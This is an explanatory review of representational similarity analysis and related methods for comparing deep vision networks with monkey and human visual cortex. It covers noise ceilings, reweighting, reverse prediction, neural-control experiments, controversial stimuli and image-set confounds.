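RSA is one of three common ways to test a model of a brain region's patterns. Another is the encoding model, which predicts the response of each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of features, such as the edges in a picture or the words that describe it. The researcher estimates the weights from part of the data and tests the predictions on the rest. Because each neuron or voxel has its own result, the researcher can map where in the brain each feature matters, which RSA cannot do. But an encoding model requires fitting many weights, and different sets of features can make the same predictions, so a successful model does not show that the brain uses those particular features.

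A pattern component model treats the units' activity profiles as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution described by G. The researcher calculates how probable the recorded data would be under each model's version of G. This method doesn't require fitting weights for individual units, but the result depends on the assumed distribution.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that all three methods test hypotheses about the same table, G. They compared the methods on simulated versions of three experiments, two on finger movements and one on pictures of objects, by counting how often each method identified the model that had generated the data. Pattern component modelling is the most powerful test when its assumptions hold. Encoding models came close when the researchers limited the size of the weights. Without that limit, a model with enough features can fit any data, and the ability to tell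 models apart fell to chance. RSA also came close when the researchers accounted for correlated errors in the distances.

Most of the improvements to RSA since 2008 are now available in rsatoolbox, a free Python package that van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Its developers began work in public in 2019 and wrote it from scratch, although an older MATLAB toolbox has a similar name. The package handles every step from importing recordings to comparing models, and includes distance measures designed for neurons whose noise grows with their firing rate.

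Van den Bosch and colleagues base the choice of method on what the model predicts and how the experimenter collected the data. If a model predicts only the order of the distances, they recommend a rank correlation. If the noise differs between stimuli or is correlated between them, the distances need cross-validation, which requires repeated measurements. If the noise is uneven and there are no repeated measurements, even the order of the distances is unreliable, and they advise designing a different experiment.

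The journal eLife published the paper with comments from two reviewers. Both praised the toolbox, but one noted that the authors recommend only a few of its many measures and do not explain when the others are preferable. The reviewer also asked for more on how to use the toolbox to compare neural network models with brain data.

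## Deep vision networks compared with visual cortex

Representational similarity analysis works the same way when one of the two systems is an artificial network. The researcher shows the network the same pictures that the animals or people saw, treats all the units in one layer as the population, and records one activity pattern per picture. The layer's RDM then has the same rows and columns as the RDM of a cortical area. A network with eight layers has eight populations to compare with cortex, so researchers also ask which layer, if any, resembles which area.

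Engineers know exactly how they built and trained a network, so if one of its layers has the same geometry as monkey IT, they can conclude that its design and training are enough to produce that geometry, although the brain may produce it in another way. Comparing two species can't support this kind of conclusion, because nobody designed either brain.

### The 2014 comparison

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with IT. The brain data came from the 2008 study, in which four people saw 96 pictures, half of them showing animate things, and monkeys saw 92 of the 96.

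Twenty-seven of the representations came from older models. Some, such as HMAX, imitated the known stages of the visual system. Others were engineers' descriptions of edges, textures or colours. Sixteen needed no training, nine were learned from pictures without category labels, and two were learned from 884 pictures labelled as animate or inanimate. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also made a 28th representation by combining all 27 with equal weight.

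The next eight representations were the layers of a single deep network, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012. It had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories through supervised training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Supervised training adjusts a network's weights to bring its answers closer to labels supplied by people. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte built the last of the 37 representations from this network's layers.

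They compared RDMs using Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation. Across all pairs of distances, it is the share that the two RDMs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its values tend to be lower than Pearson correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.49 between monkeys and humans.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the brain data contain noise and people differ. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the correlation it would reach. Its lower bound is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean RDM of the others. Its upper bound is the highest average correlation that any RDM could have with the RDMs of all four people. For human IT, the bounds were 0.26 and 0.48. Two monkeys were too few to estimate a ceiling.

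| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT | Human early visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single older model (a version of HMAX in each case) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Layer 3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Layer 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Layer 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
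| Layer 6 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Layer 8 (scores for the 1,000 categories) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Layers and category features, fitted to human IT | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.26–0.48 | not estimated | 0.13–0.40 |

Layer 7 matched human IT best, and significantly better than the combined older models. It also matched monkey IT better than those models, but not significantly. Layers 2 and 3 best matched early visual cortex, so the order of the layers roughly followed that of the cortical stages. The match with IT dropped at layer 8, whose units correspond to the labels the engineers had chosen.

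The older models lacked the category clusters found in IT. Categories such as "animate" and "face" accounted for 40% of the variance in the human IT distances, but for less than 16% in each of the 28 older representations, after the researchers added noise to make the comparison fair. Several older models grouped the human faces together, which were mostly photographed from the front and looked alike. IT puts human and animal faces in one cluster, but none of the older models did.

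Representations that matched IT better were also better for recognising objects. A linear decoder could tell animate from inanimate pictures 96% of the time from layer 7 and 76% of the time from the combined older models. Across 35 representations, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the match to human IT. Because the clustering of pictures into animate and inanimate groups could produce this correlation by itself, the researchers also measured the match using only distances within each group. The correlation fell to 0.45 but remained significant.

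In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that explaining IT requires supervised training with a large number of labels. Their comparison supports this less firmly than the title suggests, because the deep network differed from the older models in depth, number of units and number of training images as well as in labels. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs before and after training to separate the effects of training and design. Training improved the match to IT, so design alone did not explain it.

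Training a network turned out to matter more than giving it category labels. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had wondered whether a network could develop an IT-like geometry by learning only to recognise different images of the same individual object. In 2022, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez tried something close to this. They trained networks without category labels to produce similar patterns for altered copies of the same photograph. These networks matched human brain scans about as well as networks trained with labels.

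### What reweighting does to the conclusion

Layer 7's correlation of 0.24 was just below the noise ceiling, so the network did not fully explain the data. Compared with IT, the network separated human from animal faces and natural from artificial objects more strongly, and animate from inanimate things less strongly.

A feature can be present in a layer and still have little effect on the distances if few units follow it, or follow it weakly. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte therefore tried to change the emphasis. They first trained three linear decoders on layer 7, using 884 separate pictures, to detect animate things, faces and bodies, and treated each decoder's output as a new feature. They then gave one weight to each of the eight layers and each of the three new features. With squared distances, the RDM of the weighted combination is simply a weighted sum of the separate RDMs:

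D = v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + … + v₁₁D₁₁

where no v is negative. The researchers chose the weights that brought D closest to the human IT distances for 88 of the pictures, predicted the distances among the other eight, and repeated this with different pictures left out. The correlation with human IT rose to 0.38, well inside the noise ceiling.

This result weakens the claim that a network trained to classify photographs arrives at the geometry of IT by itself, because the successful model also includes three category distinctions that the researchers added, already knowing that IT emphasised them, and 11 weights that they fitted to brain data. The model doesn't explain why IT emphasises those distinctions, as the two authors acknowledge. The noise ceiling was also wide, so a model inside it may still differ from IT in ways that scans of four people can't reveal.

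But the result strengthens a more modest claim, that the network contains the features needed to reproduce the geometry. Fitting alone can't explain the match, because when the researchers fitted the older models in the same way, with 31 weights, the models' correlation with human IT fell from 0.17 to 0.13. The weights fitted for the deep network also worked for monkeys, with a correlation of 0.40, although the researchers had fitted them only to human data.

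Storrs and colleagues allowed more fitting, with weights for patterns of activity within each layer as well as for whole layers. After training and fitting, all nine designs predicted human IT well. This supports deep networks in general as models of IT, but it makes it harder to find out which design is most like the brain.

### Predicting neurons from model units

The other main method is the encoding model, with the network's units as its features. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues applied it to deep networks and monkey IT in 2014. If xᵢ(s) is the activity of unit i for picture s, the predicted response of a neuron is

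ŷ(s) = b + β₁x₁(s) + β₂x₂(s) + … + βₙxₙ(s)

The researcher fits b and the weights β separately for every neuron.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys that saw 22,248 photographs. It kept the 298 recording sites that responded most consistently when a picture was repeated. It reduced each model's activity to 50 dimensions and fitted weights to predict each site's responses from those dimensions, with a penalty on large weights. The model's score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures, averaged over the sites and then over the two monkeys.

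Researchers disagree about which method is right. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues for prediction because a good mechanistic model of the brain should be able to predict firing rates, which RSA does not do. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte chose RSA because they had only 96 pictures, and a regression on their largest model would have needed 2.9 million weights, one per unit, for every neuron or voxel.

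The two methods can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a piece of cortex has two neurons, one that responds strongly to whether a picture shows a cat or a van and one that responds weakly to whether it is black or white. Model A has units for both features, but its color unit responds strongly and its category unit weakly. Model B has only the category unit. The numbers below are for the four cat and van pictures used earlier.

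| | Cortex | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category unit (cat, van) | +3, −3 | +1, −1 | +3, −3 |
| Colour unit (black, white) | +1, −1 | +3, −3 | none |
| Squared distance when only colour differs | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Squared distance when only category differs | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Squared distance when both differ | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Pearson correlation with cortex RDM | | −0.32 | 0.99 |
| Neurons that a linear model can predict | | both | category only |

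RSA strongly favours model B, because colour affects the distances in cortex so little that leaving it out barely lowers a model's score. Linear prediction favours model A, because a regression can multiply one unit by 3 and divide the other by 3. Regression can undo any stretching of the space that leaves the features recoverable, whereas RSA requires a model to match the relative strength of the features. The reweighting in the 2014 study was a compromise between the two methods, with 11 adjustable weights.

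Linear prediction also doesn't penalize a model for extra features. If model A had a thousand more units that responded to background texture, the regression could set their weights to zero and still predict both neurons, but the extra units would change the RDM.

### Better classifiers no longer fit IT better

Artificial networks are no longer becoming more like the brain as they get better at recognising objects, a trend that in 2014 seemed likely to continue. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reports that networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of IT neurons, and that scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years.

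Mineault first heard DiCarlo remark around 2018 that newer models seemed to match the brain less well. Drew Linsley and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 for networks whose first answer is right for more than about 70% of test photographs. The more accurate of these networks explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and agree less with human judgements. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found in the same year that, by contrast, training on more data keeps making networks' behaviour more like people's, although the match with neurons levels off.

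The 2014 correlation between accuracy and fit is compatible with this decline. Krizhevsky's network gave the right first answer for only about 60% of photographs, so every model in that study was below the range where the decline begins. A survey that includes many weak models could still show a positive correlation overall.

Why the trend ended is unclear. A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab argues that networks should be expected to diverge from the brain once they outperform people, because the best solution to a task need not be the human one. That might explain a decline among the best-performing networks, but not why scores stopped rising at about half of the variance explained. Mineault thinks that more and broader data will not close the gap. If so, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable networks converge on one shared geometry, does not extend fully to the brain.

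### Predicting the network from the neurons

A regression that predicts IT neurons from a network's units ignores surplus units, so it can't detect whether the network also carries much information that IT lacks. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested for this by reversing the regression and predicting each network unit from the recorded neurons in macaque IT. If the two populations carry the same information in linearly related formats, prediction should work about equally well in both directions.

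Muzellec and Kar found that neurons in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicted the units of deep vision networks less well than the units predicted the neurons. When they used one monkey's IT to predict another's, the predictions were similarly accurate in both directions. They concluded that the networks contain dimensions that IT lacks.

The comparison between monkeys shows that the method can give a symmetrical result, but it is less useful for ruling out noise as a cause of the asymmetry between network and monkey. Recordings from two monkeys are about equally noisy, so noise harms predictions in both directions alike. A network's activity has no noise, so only the regression from neurons to units has noisy predictors, which make its predictions worse. The recorded neurons are also a small sample of IT, while the network's units are a complete layer, so some units that seem to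 have no counterpart may have one among the unrecorded neurons.

Behavioural evidence does not depend on the size of the asymmetry. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar sorted a network's units by how well IT predicted them. The best-predicted units accounted better than the worst-predicted ones for which objects humans and macaques find easy or hard to tell apart. If IT predicted some units poorly only because of bad sampling, there would be no obvious reason for those units to be less related to behaviour.

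The size of the asymmetry also depends on how the network is trained. Engineers can make a network adversarially robust by training it on pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool it, until the alterations no longer work. Mineault notes that IT predicts the units of robust networks better than those of ordinary ones. One interpretation is that ordinary networks learn many fragile features that help with their training photographs but that brains never use.

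This result seems to conflict with a 2025 study in which Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner found a small set of dimensions that many networks share with one another and with the brain. Mineault suggests both results are right. Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to the dimensions along which activity varies most. A network could share those with the brain and also have many weaker dimensions of its own, which would hardly affect an RDM.

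### Testing models with images that control neurons

Photographs are a limited test of a model because features that occur together in them can substitute for one another in a regression. A stronger test is to use the model to design a new image, predict how a neuron will respond to it, and then record the response. In 2019, MIT News reported an early version of this test, in which researchers used a network to create images that made chosen neurons in the visual cortex very active.

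Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues have since made the test more demanding (*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, Kempner Institute, October 2026). Many networks predict neurons' responses to photographs about equally well, and the researchers wanted to know whether these networks are equally good accounts of what the neurons respond to.

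They recorded a monkey's neurons while it looked at photographs, and fitted a linear model to predict each neuron's firing from each network's units. They then used the network to alter a starting image, strengthening or weakening the features that the fitted model relied on. They aimed for 11 target firing rates, some within the range the neuron had shown for photographs and some far beyond it. They showed the altered images to the same monkey and checked whether the neuron's firing rose from one image to the next as predicted. A model could fail by changing the neuron's firing too little, or by losing control of it outside the range shown for photographs.

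The team's earlier report, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 network with an adversarially robust version. The two predicted neurons' responses to photographs almost equally well but differed dramatically in how well they controlled the neurons. Images made with the robust version and shown a day later reliably moved the neurons' firing through the intended levels. Robust networks therefore do better on two different tests, control and reverse prediction.

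*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* lists two more findings from this work. Models that fail at control tend to produce images with changes in very fine detail, which have little effect on neurons. Some of these models can still predict which images made by other models will work. The abstract explains this pattern using linear regression, and a small invented example shows how it can arise.

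Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, so its response equals shape. A fitted model wrongly includes fine detail and predicts shape + 2 × detail. In photographs, shape has a variance of 1, detail has a variance of 0.01, and the two are independent. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is then 1/√1.04, or about 0.98. The error barely lowers the correlation because detail varies so little across the photographs.

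If the faulty model is used to design an image, the most efficient way to raise its predicted response is to change the features in proportion to their weights, raising shape by 1 and detail by 2. The predicted response then rises by 5, but the neuron's response rises by only 1. If a correct model instead designs an image by raising shape by 5, the faulty model predicts a rise of 5, which matches the neuron's response. The faulty model can therefore accurately predict responses to another model's images even though it can't design good images itself.

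These experiments change the picture without intervening on the brain. They can show that a neuron responds to a feature rather than to something that usually accompanies it. Kriegeskorte's full definition of a representation also requires that later areas use the neuron's activity, which these experiments can't test.

### Choosing images on which models disagree

Kriegeskorte and his colleagues address the same problem by choosing stimuli that distinguish between the candidate models, which they call controversial stimuli. Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte published a review of the approach in August (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Publication*, 2026).

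In an interview in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and most models recognise ordinary digits almost perfectly, so testing with them can't distinguish the models. The researcher has a computer alter an image until one model classifies it as a 3 and another as a 7. People then judge the image, and the researcher checks which model better predicts their judgements. The same procedure works with neural responses in place of judgements.

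Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte carried out this experiment in 2020 with several kinds of network. Some only learned to label images, while others also learned what images of each digit tend to look like. A network of the second kind best predicted people's judgements of digits, but no network fully explained them.

The review connects the method with Bayesian optimal experimental design, in which a researcher chooses the experiment expected to most change the probabilities of the competing theories. Even a thousand photographs can't help a researcher choose between two models that agree on all of them, however well both models perform. This may be why so many networks have similar scores.

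The method can only rank the models a researcher includes, so the top-ranked model may still be a poor account of the brain. The images are also often strange, and a model that fails on them might be adequate for ordinary vision, where such images never occur. Kriegeskorte would presumably reply that a model that performs the same computations as the brain should make the same errors.

### The debate over prediction and explanation

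Several research groups are training large networks directly on brain recordings, hoping that more data will keep improving their predictions. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models this year. On 11 November, The Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington. They disagreed about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body.

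Mineault argues that if capable networks and brains tend to arrive at similar representations, researchers should expect similarity, and the differences become "a central object of study". A predictive model is then useful even where it fails, because its failures point to what is peculiar about the brain, such as its wiring or the limits on its size and energy. If this convergence were complete, neuroscientists could simply wait for better AI models, and Mineault presents evidence of divergence partly to argue that waiting would not be enough.

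In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva defends these models for another reason. Nobody built them to explain the brain, but researchers can alter them and observe the effects, much as biologists learn about humans by experimenting on mice. A high prediction score is a starting point, but a model's value for this purpose also depends on how easily researchers can experiment on it.

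The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does, and that models should include feedback, the mechanics of the body, and the division of the nervous system into modules. This criticism applies to nearly every experiment in this section. The monkeys and people kept their eyes on a fixed point while pictures appeared, and most of the networks processed each picture in a single pass with no feedback. A model could predict such responses perfectly without including how an animal moves its eyes to find out more.

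People also disagree about what an explanation is for. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen wanted a description short enough to understand. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which needs only four variables. But a doctor who wants to know which drug or pattern of stimulation will work may not need a short description if a long one predicts correctly.

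The control experiments are evidence against treating a high score on photographs as an explanation, because networks with nearly the same score can make quite different predictions about new images. The experiments also suggest that the dispute is partly about which predictions a model should have to get right. A model that correctly predicted how neurons respond to designed images, and what happens when someone silences part of the circuit, would pass tests that many neuroscientists use to judge explanations, though it might still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

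## Similar geometry from different features: misleading image sets

An RDM contains the distances between activity patterns, but not the stimulus features that produced those distances. Two systems that respond to different features can therefore have matching RDMs if those features vary together in the stimuli. A factor that varies along with the one a researcher cares about is called a confound. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained networks to show how close a match a confound can produce. They were responding to claims such as Kriegeskorte's (2015) that deep networks learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex".

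### A match that depends on the images

Suppose one system responds only to how round an object is, and another only to how smooth its surface is. Each system has a single unit, whose activity equals the value of its feature on a scale from 0 to 6. The values below are invented.

| Image | Shape system (roundness) | Texture system (smoothness) |
|---|---|---|
| Marble | 6 | 6 |
| Plum | 5 | 5 |
| Pine cone | 2 | 2 |
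| Twig | 0 | 0 |
| Burr | 6 | 0 |
| Needle | 0 | 6 |

In the first four images, the rounder objects are also the smoother ones. In both systems, the squared distance is 1 from marble to plum and 36 from marble to twig, and the other four distances also match, so the RDMs have a correlation of 1. Decoding would also be misleading, because a decoder could recover smoothness from the shape system when, as in this set, an object's roundness determines its smoothness.

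The burr is round but rough, and the needle is thin but smooth. With these objects added, the two RDMs no longer match. The marble and the burr are identical in the shape system but 36 apart in the texture system, and the reverse is true of the marble and the needle. Across all 15 pairs, the correlation between the RDMs is −0.08.

Adding a hundred more objects like the first four would not have exposed the problem. The RDMs would still match perfectly, and a shuffling test would give an even smaller p-value. Bootstrapping would not help either, because it resamples the same images, and neither would cross-validation, because the match does not come from noise.

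The RDMs of the first four images would also match if the rounder objects were the rougher ones, because squaring a difference removes its sign. The two features only need to put the same pairs of images far apart. Dujmović and colleagues use the term "second-order confound" for a feature that reproduces another feature's distances in this way.

Their simplest simulation uses points with two coordinates instead of images. In one system, the similarity of two points x and y depends on the straight-line distance between them:

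k₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the other system, similarity depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin:

k₂(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The first set of points has two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart, and their directions from the origin differ by 76 degrees. Both systems therefore separate the clusters, and their similarity tables are highly correlated. The second set has clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the second system cannot separate the clusters well and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a mimic effect and the change in score between sets a modulation effect.

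### Networks that classify photographs by one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then produced the mimic effect in deep networks. They took VGG-16, a standard vision network already trained to classify photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories that include dogs, cats, aeroplanes and ships. They recorded activity patterns in a late layer for 100 test photographs from each category, and calculated the median correlation distance for each pair of categories.

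Next, a search algorithm adjusted ten positions in the image, one for each category, until the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between the network's patterns for the categories. For example, if the network's patterns for dogs and cats were close together, the positions for dogs and cats usually were too. The researchers changed one pixel in every photograph, at the position for its category, and trained another copy of VGG-16 on the altered photographs. This network could identify a photograph's category from the changed pixel alone.

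The second network came to rely completely on the pixel. It classified new photographs perfectly when they contained the pixel and performed near chance when they did not. The original network was equally accurate with and without the pixel. Yet when both networks processed photographs that contained the pixel, their RDMs matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks.

As controls, the researchers trained networks with pixel positions chosen so that the distances between them were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the distances in the original network. These networks also used the pixel to classify perfectly, but their RDMs matched the original network's much less closely. When the researchers removed the pixels from the test photographs, all the pixel-trained networks matched the original poorly. The high score therefore depended on where the pixels were, not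 just on the networks' shared design or ability to sort photographs into the same ten categories.

The final comparison used only 50 photographs, the five from each category whose patterns were closest to the category's average. This selection probably helped the match, because choosing typical examples makes differences between categories dominate the RDM, and those are the differences the pixels reproduced.

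### The comparison with monkey and human cortex

The next experiment replaced the original network with recordings from monkey IT, taken from two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories, such as faces, fruits, chairs and planes. Dujmović and colleagues computed an RDM for the eight categories and used the search algorithm to choose positions that reproduced its distances. They marked each position with a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because networks trained on so few images had trouble learning from a single pixel. They also trained the networks from scratch, so that no features from earlier training could explain a match.

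A network that relied entirely on the patches matched monkey IT as closely as a network trained normally on photographs did. The match was significantly worse when the patches' positions were unrelated or negatively related to the monkeys' RDM.

This is strong evidence that a high score does not guarantee shared features, but the experiment differs from ordinary RSA in important ways. The monkeys never saw the patches, because their recordings came from an earlier study with unaltered images. The researchers also used the monkeys' RDM to place the patches, which nobody does when testing a real model. The RDM had only 28 distances, and the algorithm could adjust 16 numbers to fit them, two coordinates for each patch.

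In the last experiment, the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to image category instead of fitting their positions to brain data. They tested the networks on the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans, and trained them on another 818 pictures in the same six categories. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the image and pixels for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. Averaged over five such arrangements, the networks matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did. Networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

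Any feature whose distances follow the same hierarchy of categories could therefore produce a similar match. Such features are likely to exist, because dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. The 2008 study provides some evidence against the simplest ones, since RDMs based on colours and silhouettes did not show the category clusters found in IT. But it found no significant match between species within human faces or within animal faces, two of the six categories. Its matches within broader groups, such as all animate pictures, could partly reflect the finer categories inside them.

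Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences of this kind are "not just possible but also probable". Their simulations are better evidence that such mistakes are possible than that they are probable. They acknowledge that the results cannot show whether a second-order confound produced the matches in earlier studies. Finding such a confound would require removing candidate features from the images and checking whether the match remains.

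### Evidence from ordinary image sets

Image sets that nobody designed to mislead may also distort comparisons. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) studied Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the responses of IT neurons. They used the same images as the macaque experiment, in which objects appear on unrelated backgrounds. A good proportion of the networks' scores came from the backgrounds rather than the objects, although the benchmark is meant to evaluate models of object recognition. Brain-Score's neural predictions use regression, so replacing RSA with regression does not solve the problem.

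The modulation effect also has a parallel in real data. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, an earlier version of their paper, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that the match between networks and human visual cortex can range from near the noise ceiling to no correlation at all, depending on the images. A score from one set of images is therefore weak evidence about how the systems would compare on another. The range does not prove that a confound caused the high scores, since a network could share some features with the brain and lack others.

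Philosophical holists could object that the geometry is itself the representation. They hold that a pattern gets its content from its relations to the system's other patterns, so two systems with the same distances represent the same things by definition. Edelman's slogan that representation is "representation of similarities" suggests something close to this. But Kriegeskorte's definition requires a pattern to convey information about something, and roundness and smoothness are different properties. Holists also have to account for the modulation effect, because on their view the shape and texture systems would represent the same things when tested with four images and different things when tested with six.

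### When symmetric stimuli hide a similarity

Correlated features can make systems that use different information look alike. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, where symmetric stimuli can make systems that perform the same task equally well look different.

Their main assumption is that some transformation leaves the distribution of stimuli unchanged. For example, if edges are equally common at every orientation, rotating them all by 20 degrees does not change how common each orientation is. They also assume that the task has the same symmetry. Rotating an edge by 20 degrees must rotate the correct answer by 20 degrees, and the same error must be equally bad at every orientation.

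If every neuron in a population shifts its preferred direction by 20 degrees, the population responds to a stimulus at 50 degrees exactly as it used to respond to one at 30 degrees. Later processing can compensate by adding 20 degrees to its answer. The two directions are equally common and errors at each are equally serious, so the average error does not change. This remains true with noisy neurons if the noise depends on the stimulus only through the neurons' average responses.

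The distances between patterns can nevertheless change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth work with the table of inner products, the table G from which the squared distances follow. If h(x) is the pattern for stimulus x, written as a column, and h′(x) is the pattern after the shift, they prove that G stays the same for all pairs of stimuli only if

h′(x) = O h(x) for every x

where O is a rotation or reflection of the activity space. Turning the stimuli does not generally have this effect on the patterns, because a neuron's response cannot fall below zero.

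Their smallest example has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The table shows the patterns before and after a 45-degree shift.

| Stimulus | Neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Neurons prefer 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
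| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

Before the shift, each stimulus activates its own neuron, and all six squared distances are 2. After the shift, neighbouring stimuli share a neuron, so their squared distance falls to 1, while that between opposite stimuli stays at 2. Both populations still encode direction perfectly, because adding the neurons' preferred directions, weighted by their activity, gives the exact direction of any stimulus, much like the population vector in motor cortex.

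The effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows. For n neurons with tuning as broad as in the example, where n is a multiple of four, the normalised similarity between neighbouring stimuli varies with the shift by

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. The effect would therefore be barely noticeable in a large population with broad tuning, but it stays noticeable if each neuron responds to only a narrow range of directions. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation with 15 neurons, training sorted them into four groups, with the same preference within each group. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

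Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also tested the effect in networks that learned from images. They rotated a picture of one handwritten Japanese character to 180 orientations and trained small networks to reproduce the pictures. They repeated the training 1,000 times from different random starting points and estimated the shift in each network's preferred orientations. Among networks with 15 active units, the estimated shift correlated strongly with how similar the network's activity patterns were for two orientations 25 degrees apart (r = 0.76), but not with how accurately the network reproduced the pictures (r = 0.03). The more two networks differed in their shift, the less similar their geometries were (r = −0.91).

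Evidence from large vision networks is much weaker. The geometries of three pretrained networks also changed as the researchers rotated the starting image, but these networks had learned from ordinary photographs, in which upright objects are far more common than upside-down ones. Rotating the image could therefore change what the networks do as well as their geometry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present this result only as proof that the geometry can change. They also don't consider the change always misleading, since a researcher studying how neurons divide up the directions would want to detect it.

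### Which replies remove which confound

The most direct way to deal with correlated features is to vary them independently, as the burr and the needle do in the small example. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends manipulating images this way before drawing conclusions from RSA. This removes a confound the researcher has thought of, but photographs have too many features for any image set to separate them all. It also doesn't fix the problem caused by symmetry, because a set with equally many edges at every orientation is perfectly balanced and still has that symmetry.

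Removing the confound statistically is harder. In 2022, Tianyu Cui and colleagues proposed subtracting from each similarity table the part that input similarity predicts. This can help when two systems look alike only because both preserve the similarity of the raw images. It would probably miss the single-pixel confound, though, because moving a white pixel a short distance changes as many pixel values as moving it across the image. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the method can't generally remove the effect of symmetry either. It subtracts the same table from both versions of a shifted population, so the difference between them remains.

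Another reply is to test many rival models on new stimuli, including images chosen because the models' predictions for them differ. This can expose a confound if one of the rivals uses the confounded feature. A researcher can check in advance whether the stimuli are adequate by simulating data from each model and testing whether the analysis identifies the model that produced them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes this check, called model recovery, as the gold standard. With the first four images in the small example, the analysis would fail to distinguish the shape system from the texture system, and the researcher would know to change the images before recording from any neurons. However, if nobody had thought to include a texture model, the check could succeed even if the shape model was wrong.

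Rival models could also help with symmetry if the researcher included shifted versions of each model and compared the brain with the closest version. The researcher would first have to know the symmetry, which is easy to identify for the orientation of an edge but not for most properties of natural images.

Dujmović and colleagues also recommend combining RSA with other measures, such as regression and decoding. In *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?*, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that regression was better than RSA at selecting the right model when researchers have direct measurements of the response to each stimulus. But if all the measures use the same images, they can share the same confound.

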